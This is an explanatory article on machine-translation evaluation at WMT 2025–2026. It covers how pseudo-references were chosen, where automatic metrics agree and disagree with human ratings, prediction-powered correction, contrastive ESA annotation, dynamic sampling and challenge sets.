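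The researchers ran a language identifier over the selected translations, and it flagged 154 as in the wrong language. For Kazakh, 54 of 198 were wrong, nearly all of them in Russian. For Belarusian, 63 of 198 were in Ukrainian or Russian. Nine of the 154 were false alarms, because the identifier mistook Indonesian for Malay. The rest were mostly fluent translations into a neighbouring language with much more training data. When the researchers instead took the three best candidates and kept the one closest to the other two, the identifier still flagged 87 selections, because candidates in the same wrong language resemble each other.

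The solution was to include the language in the choice. The program converts each metric's scores to z, the number of standard deviations above the average candidate for that document, and then computes

final score = weighted sum of z − 3 × p

where p is the identifier's confidence that the candidate is in the wrong language, and 0 if the language is right. Suppose a Russian candidate for a Kazakh document has a z of 1.2 and the identifier is 98% confident. Its final score is 1.2 − 2.94 = −1.74, and a Kazakh candidate with a z of 0.9 wins easily. With this penalty, the identifier flagged no selected translation.

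To set the weights, Kanojia and colleagues tested the three metrics on 25,824 translations that people had rated for WMT 2025. Choosing a reference means choosing among good candidates, so they focused on the translations that people had rated highest. On these, the correlation with human scores was 0.495 for MetricX, 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for COMETKiwi. They therefore chose references by MetricX score and used xCOMET only to break near-ties. Across all the WMT 2026 candidates, the three metrics had agreed closely, but mainly because each separated usable translations from broken ones.

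The researchers also entered their pseudo-references in the general task, so annotators rated them like any other system. The pseudo-references did about as well as the strongest entrants where the program had kept a translation from a leading commercial model, but scored up to 17 ESA points lower elsewhere. A reference that much worse than the systems being scored will lower the scores of good translations that differ from it.

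The origin of the references could also favour some systems. TranslateGemma, a Google translation model, supplied about 25% of the selected texts, and Tencent's HY-MT1.5 supplied about 17%. A later model from either family may use similar wording and score higher on chrF for that reason alone. This bias does not affect the official ranking, which is based on human judgments, but anyone who reuses the test set with a reference-based metric should check where each reference came from.

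### When an automatic ranking is still reasonable

WMT's 2026 model compression task, in which teams try to make translation models smaller and more efficient, still uses automatic scores to measure translation quality. It shares its languages, test data and automatic scoring method with the general task. In the constrained track, all teams compress the same base model. This makes an automatic comparison safer than in the general task, because the entries inherit the same style and any bias towards that style affects them about equally. Compression can also damage quality enough for a metric to detect it easily. This argument is weaker for the unconstrained track, where teams may start from any model with fewer than 20 billion parameters and train it further. A team could choose a base model that suits the metric, or tune its model on a metric.

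The main argument for automatic ranking is that human evaluation takes so much time. In the 14 directions of WMT 2025 that used ESA, annotators made about 106,000 ratings. At the average times the organisers report, that is roughly 2,100 hours of work, or 150 hours per direction for about 18 systems and the reference. More than half of the systems entered for English to Japanese received no human ratings, and including them at the same level of detail would have more than doubled the work for that direction. Human evaluation on this scale would take too long for a developer who wants to compare 50 versions of a model every week.

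Automatic scores are also available sooner than human ones. The 2024 preliminary ranking appeared in July, but the human results appeared in November, too late for teams to fix mistakes in their systems for that year's task. An early check only has to separate working systems from broken ones, and AutoRank did that well. Its scores were enough to show that CycleL's output was unusable.

Some languages have few annotators, and their ratings may be poor. For English to Maasai in 2025, the correlation between annotators was 0.17 and even the human reference averaged 9.6 out of 100, so the human ranking may be a poor guide to the systems' quality. Human ratings also had faults in better-resourced languages. Some Serbian annotators marked every word as an error when a system used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and their scores for such texts ranged from 10 to 90. A researcher who re-rated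 40 documents concluded that the official results had probably underrated two systems for this reason.

Automatic scores are least reliable where annotators are hardest to find. The 2025 organisers ranked 15 further translation directions by automatic scores alone, including English to Marathi and English to Kannada. Marathi had no reference translations and was among the three target languages on which the metrics agreed least with each other. Some systems wrote partly or mostly in Hindi instead of Marathi, and some of the Kannada output was in the script used for Hindi. Without human ratings, a ranking in such a direction can support a claim that one system works and another fails, provided that someone has checked the language of the output, but not a claim about which of two working systems is better.

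## Combining several metrics with human judgement

Choosing between two working systems takes human ratings, but few teams can afford to have people rate every version of a model. Automatic scores can reduce the number of ratings and show where to spend them, as long as the team decides how to use the scores before seeing them. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Record every metric that played a part in building each system, whether in filtering, tuning or choosing among candidates.
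2. Keep at least one evaluator of a different kind out of development.
3. Name the main metric, the test set and the smallest gap that would matter before computing any scores.
4. Read the segments on which the evaluators disagree most.
5. Have people rate a random sample of segments wherever the decision is still close.

Recording which systems used re-ranking matters because readers can't allow for a bias they don't know about. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns about re-ranked systems, but the warning helps only readers who know which systems those are. Naming the main metric early stops a developer from later picking whichever one favours the system they prefer. Averaging every available metric doesn't remove the need to choose, because weak metrics can dilute strong ones.

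To find the segments where the metrics disagree most, the developer takes the gap between the two systems' scores on each segment and, for each metric, divides it by the standard deviation of that metric's gaps. This puts all the metrics on the same scale. If system A leads by 2.5 standard deviations on one metric and system B leads by 1.5 on another, the metrics are 4 apart and the segment goes near the top of the list. A fluent speaker then reads the top 50 segments without knowing which system produced each translation. These segments can explain why the metrics disagree, but they can't settle which system is better because they were chosen for being unusual.

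### When a second metric adds information

A second metric helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose two metrics have errors of the same typical size, with a correlation of c between them. Their average then has

error variance = (1 + c) ÷ 2 × the error variance of one metric

Averaging two metrics with equally large errors reduces the typical error by 29% if those errors are uncorrelated, but by only 5% if their correlation is 0.8, because the second metric then mostly repeats the first one's errors.

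Learned metrics are likely to share errors because their developers train them on the same ratings. WMT (2025) offered all participants in its 2025 evaluation task the same MQM ratings from 2020 to 2024, DA ratings from 2016 to 2022, and rankings from 2008 to 2015. If the annotators tended to reward literal translations, every metric trained on this data could learn to do the same. Agreement between COMET and MetricX is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either one and chrF or a good LLM judge.

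Metrics with different names can give nearly identical results. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared metrics on six WMT datasets. In the 2023 data, KG-BERTScore and COMETKiwi got the same results to three decimal places on almost every measure, although they had differed widely a year earlier. In the 2024 data, three pairs of metrics gave identical scores.

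LLM judges from different companies can share errors too. Guttmann and colleagues compared the error spans marked by the open model Gemma 3 with those marked by Gemini 3 Flash and by human annotators. Gemma's spans overlapped more with Gemini's (F1 of 19% to 21%) than with the annotators' (6% to 11%). Gemma and Gemini are both Google models, which may partly explain this, but Alibaba's Qwen3 showed the same pattern.

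A developer who has human ratings for a few hundred segments can directly measure how much the metrics' errors overlap. The developer puts all scores on one scale, subtracts the human rating from each metric's score, and correlates the differences across metrics. Noise in the human rating affects all of these differences and makes the correlation too high, so this works best with ratings averaged over several annotators.

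### Conflicting metrics in Gowda's compression system

In *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank*, Gowda shrank a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters for WMT's 2026 compression task, which covered translation from Czech to German, English to Chinese and English to Egyptian Arabic. Storing most of the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 helped to cut it from 23.5 to 6.7 gigabytes. To check whether the translations got worse, Gowda scored 1,121 segments from WMT 2025 with several metrics and drew 4,000 bootstrap test sets from those segments.

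The table shows how often the 16-bit model had the better average. A value near 100% favours the 16-bit model, one near 0% favours the compressed model, and one near 50% is inconclusive. NF4 is a 4-bit format from another software library.

| Metric | 4-bit weights, 16-bit calculations | 4-bit weights, 8-bit calculations | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 (largest, with reference) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
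| chrF | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| COMETKiwi-XXL | 98% | 56% | 99% |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 73% | 11% | 82% |
| COMET-22 | 59% | 89% | 48% |
| Cometoid | 41% | 7% | 45% |
| BLEURT | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| xCOMET | 35% | 53% | 10% |

MetricX, chrF and COMETKiwi-XXL nearly always rated the 16-bit model better than the compressed NF4 model, while BLEURT rated the NF4 model better on 95% of the test sets. A developer who chose a metric after seeing the results could have reported a clear loss, a clear gain or no difference.

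Gowda chose metrics based on how well they had matched human ratings in WMT's 2024 comparison. MetricX-24 was in the top group, COMETKiwi-XXL was above the older baselines, and chrF was much lower, so Gowda used MetricX as the main metric and COMETKiwi-XXL as a cross-check that needs no reference. Gowda concluded that 8-bit compression caused no detectable loss and that 4-bit compression caused a small one, but did not claim that people would notice it. This caution was justified, because MetricX error scores rose from 5.49 to 5.57 for one 4-bit version and 5.72 for another, while human ratings usually differ significantly only when MetricX-25 scores are almost 3 points apart.

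The choice of metric has weaknesses. Gowda turned to the 2024 results after seeing that the metrics gave conflicting results, and WMT's main comparison that year covered none of these three directions. In the 2025 results, chrF ranked systems more accurately than MetricX-25 did, though here the two give consistent results for the 4-bit models. Egyptian Arabic is a particular concern, because MetricX and COMETKiwi both gave misleading scores for it in 2025, and a score pooled over three directions could hide the problem.

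A second test set mattered as much as a second metric. Gowda tried to repair the 4-bit model with extra training on articles from Global Voices, a news site. After 400 steps, the MetricX error score on other Global Voices text had improved from 4.28 to 4.12, but on the WMT 2025 text it had worsened from 5.84 to 7.23. COMETKiwi-XXL showed the same pattern, and Gowda dropped the idea.

Gowda submitted four systems. The main one used 8-bit numbers, took up half the space of the 16-bit model and ran 36% faster. Another used 4-bit weights. The other two added re-ranking, in which the model generated four candidate translations and the small QE metric Cometoid picked one. Gowda did not use Cometoid to evaluate these two systems. For the 4-bit model, re-ranking improved the MetricX error score from 5.57 to 5.47 but cut the speed by more than 70%.

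Gowda also used MetricX to tune the re-ranking on the WMT 2025 text, so it was not wholly independent of development either. The gain held on the 2026 test set, which Gowda scored only after submitting, but it was again small, from 4.13 to 3.99. None of these translations had human ratings, so it is unknown whether users would find the re-ranked ones better.

### Prediction-powered evaluation

A few hundred human ratings can correct a metric's average. MintAdjust adjusts one metric with the help of others, so errors that they all share remain. Prediction-powered evaluation uses people instead:

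1. Score every segment with the metric.
2. Draw a random subset of segments and have people rate it.
3. For each rated segment, subtract the metric score from the human score, and average the differences.
4. Add this average difference to the metric's average on the remaining segments.

Suppose a system has translated 2,000 segments and people rate 200 of them. The metric averages 84 on the 1,800 unrated segments. On the rated ones it averages 83 and people average 80, which is 3 points lower, so the estimated average human rating is 84 − 3 = 81. The human ratings alone would have given 80. The metric's lower average on the rated segments suggests that they were slightly harder than the rest, and the estimate adjusts for this. If the metric scored every segment 10 points higher, the estimate would still be 94 − 13 = 81.

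Gao and colleagues apply the method to the gap between two systems' scores on the same segment. They also give the metric a weight, λ:

estimated gap = λ × (average metric gap on unrated segments) + average of (human gap − λ × metric gap) on rated segments

With λ = 1 this is the simple correction above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the metric. If L is the number of rated segments and U the number of unrated ones, the best weight is

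λ = covariance of human and metric gaps ÷ ((1 + L/U) × variance of metric gaps)

This weight also converts between scales, so the metric need not run from 0 to 100. The estimate then has

variance = (σ² ÷ L) × (1 − r² × U ÷ (L + U))

where σ² is the variance of the human gaps and r is their correlation with the metric gaps. With 200 rated segments, 1,800 unrated ones and a correlation of 0.35, the second factor is 0.89. The 200 rated segments then give as precise an answer as about 225 would without the metric.

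When most segments are unrated, the share of ratings saved is close to r². Gao and colleagues averaged r² over all pairs of systems in each dataset:

| Dataset | Best metric | COMET | COMETKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 15.5% (MetricX) | 14.0% | 10.1% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 13.5% (MetricX) | 10.2% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 9.3% (COMET) | 9.3% | 6.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
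| English to Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% (COMETKiwi) | 14.9% | 18.6% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 10.1% (COMETKiwi-XXL) | 9.6% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% (MetricX-24) | 11.2% | 2.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |

Even the best metric saved less than a fifth of the human ratings. Metrics partly measure how hard a source text is to translate, which helps predict each system's score but cancels out in the difference between two systems' scores. For Czech to Ukrainian, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.43 for single translations and 0.25 for differences between systems.

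A metric that ranks systems well doesn't necessarily save the most human ratings. In the Czech-to-Ukrainian data, chrF had a slightly higher SPA than MetricX-24, 0.901 against 0.890, but saved fewer ratings because it was worse on individual segments. Having people rate both systems on the same segments often saves more ratings than any metric. If people had rated different segments for each system, they would have needed 16% to 181% more ratings on average, depending on the dataset, to reach the same precision.

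The correction's greater benefit is that it guards against false confidence. Gao and colleagues first computed 95% confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge, without human ratings. These intervals were very narrow and contained the true gap in human ratings only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those computed from human ratings alone.

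### What breaks the correction

The method fails if the rated subset isn't random. Suppose a metric overrates short segments by 1 point and long ones by 6, and a test set has equal numbers of each. The right correction is −3.5 points. If annotators rate only the short segments because they are quicker to do, the correction is −1 and the estimate is 2.5 points too high. For the same reason, segments that a developer picked because the metrics disagreed on them must stay out of the random sample.

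Choosing segments for human rating by their automatic scores can be safe if the sampling is proportional. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied this on preference data and question answering, not translation. It recommends starting by dividing items into bands by automatic score and drawing the same share at random from each. Concentrating the ratings in some bands helped in some cases but increased the error where human judgements varied widely despite confident scores. In one comparison, 95% intervals covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

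A very small sample is also risky. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with only 20 rated segments, the standard test found a difference between equal systems in 7% to 12% of trials instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test stayed close to 5%.

Each system also needs its own correction, because a metric usually overrates a system that used it for MBR decoding by more than it overrates other systems. If humans rate output from each system, the estimate remains valid even under metric interference, though using the metric may then save fewer ratings. The correction can't remove annotators' errors, because it treats their average rating as the truth.

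### Contrastive ESA

Making each rating faster and more consistent can save more annotation effort than using a metric. *Contrastive ESA*, by Zouhar and colleagues, tests the side-by-side version of ESA that WMT adopted in 2026. Annotators now score in steps of 5 points, with a written description for each range. Seeing an error in one translation helps them notice it in another, and they read the source only once.

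The main experiment used 97 English segments with ten Japanese translations of each, nine from machine systems and one from a person. Professional translators rated the translations, seeing one to four on the screen at a time. To measure consistency, the researchers included some translations twice and had two groups of annotators each complete all the ratings.

| Translations on screen | Time per translated segment | Average difference between two annotators | Average difference when one annotator rated twice | Stability of the ranking |
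|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 points | 9.7 points | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 points | 14.1 points | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 points | 10.5 points | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 points | 8.4 points | 0.797 |

Stability measures how closely the system ranking based on some of the ratings correlates with the ranking based on all of them. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations at a time, which took 31% less time than showing one and gave the closest agreement between annotators.

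The 31% figure compares two forms of the new method, not the new method with standard ESA. In a smaller test, other annotators took 11% longer with the new guidelines and one translation on screen than with standard ESA, but the difference between annotators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. If both results held for the same annotators, the new method with three translations on screen would take about a quarter less time than standard ESA.

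Showing translations together slightly biases their scores. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the screen. Random grouping spreads this effect across systems, but the gap between the best systems can be smaller than half a point. Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed Algharb by 0.8 points with two translations on screen, but led it by 0.6 with three and by 0.1 with four.

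### Dynamic sampling

*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* explains how to collect fewer ratings for weak systems. Annotators first rate every system on five segments. Software then picks the next system to rate, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank, and updates the ranking as ratings come in. With 15 systems and 3,000 ratings, the top system would get roughly 900 ratings and the bottom one 60, instead of 200 each.

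The researchers simulated this using existing ratings from 37 WMT evaluations between 2023 and 2025. They measured agreement with the full human ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect and the top places count most. Equal sampling averaged 0.924 and dynamic sampling averaged 0.951. An unrealistic method that could look up the true ranking before each step did no better.

When annotators saw easy segments first, agreement under dynamic sampling fell to 0.849, below the 0.873 for equal sampling, because systems with few ratings had been judged only on easy text and looked better than they were. Adjusting for each segment's estimated difficulty raised agreement to 0.903, but a random order is simpler and worked better.

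Annotators may also become stricter as they see more good translations, which the simulation could not test. *Pearmut* (2026), which describes an annotation tool with both contrastive rating and dynamic sampling, warns that the uneven sampling creates selection bias. It advises users to correct for this before reporting results, for example by giving more weight to ratings that had a low chance of being collected.

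### Challenge sets

Some serious errors are too rare to change an average much. Suppose a system reverses a negation in five of 500 segments, and each mistake should lower the segment's score by 60 points. The true average falls by only 0.6 points, which even a good human study could miss. A challenge set collects many examples of one type of error. If it has 200 pairs of translations that differ only in a negation, a metric that is insensitive to negation will score the correct version higher in only about half of them.

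WMT (2026) organises its challenge sets in three rounds. First, participants called Breakers write examples that they expect metrics to get wrong. Metric developers, called Builders, then score these examples along with the ordinary test data. Finally, the Breakers analyse the scores. The Builders can't easily tune their metrics to the examples because they receive them only at the scoring stage. The sets can target a linguistic phenomenon, a domain or a language pair outside the main task, so they can cover languages for which WMT has no human ratings.

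WMT's test suite task, which ran for the eighth year in a row in 2026, probes translation systems instead of metrics. Neither kind of test shows how often a problem occurs in ordinary text. A metric may be adequate for instruction manuals even if it fails on every idiom, but it is unsuitable for medical leaflets if it misses a few wrong doses.

### Noise, cost and missing annotators

Human ratings are the standard for all these methods, but raters often disagree. Guttmann and colleagues compared the two annotators who rated each segment in three translation directions at WMT 2025. The annotators' system rankings agreed with a soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) of 0.71, and their judgements of single segments agreed with an accuracy of 0.56. The errors they marked overlapped with an F1 of only 30% to 37%.

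Two small open LLM judges reached an SPA of 0.82 and 0.83 on the same data, which Guttmann and colleagues take as a sign that metrics can rank systems more consistently than a second annotator. However, the comparison favours the judges, because they were compared with the average of both annotators, which is less noisy than the single annotator with whom the second was compared. The result does show that one annotator per segment is a weak basis for a close decision.

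Detecting a 2-point gap between two systems requires rating their translations of about 750 segments, which takes roughly 23 hours at about 55 seconds per translation. A metric that reduced the number of ratings needed by 12% would save less than three hours. Detecting a 1-point gap would take four times as many ratings.

Sometimes no annotators are available. In July 2026, WMT removed English to Korean from its evaluation task because it could not obtain human ratings, and English to Japanese because it might not obtain them. Korean and Japanese each have tens of millions of speakers, so the shortage isn't limited to small languages.
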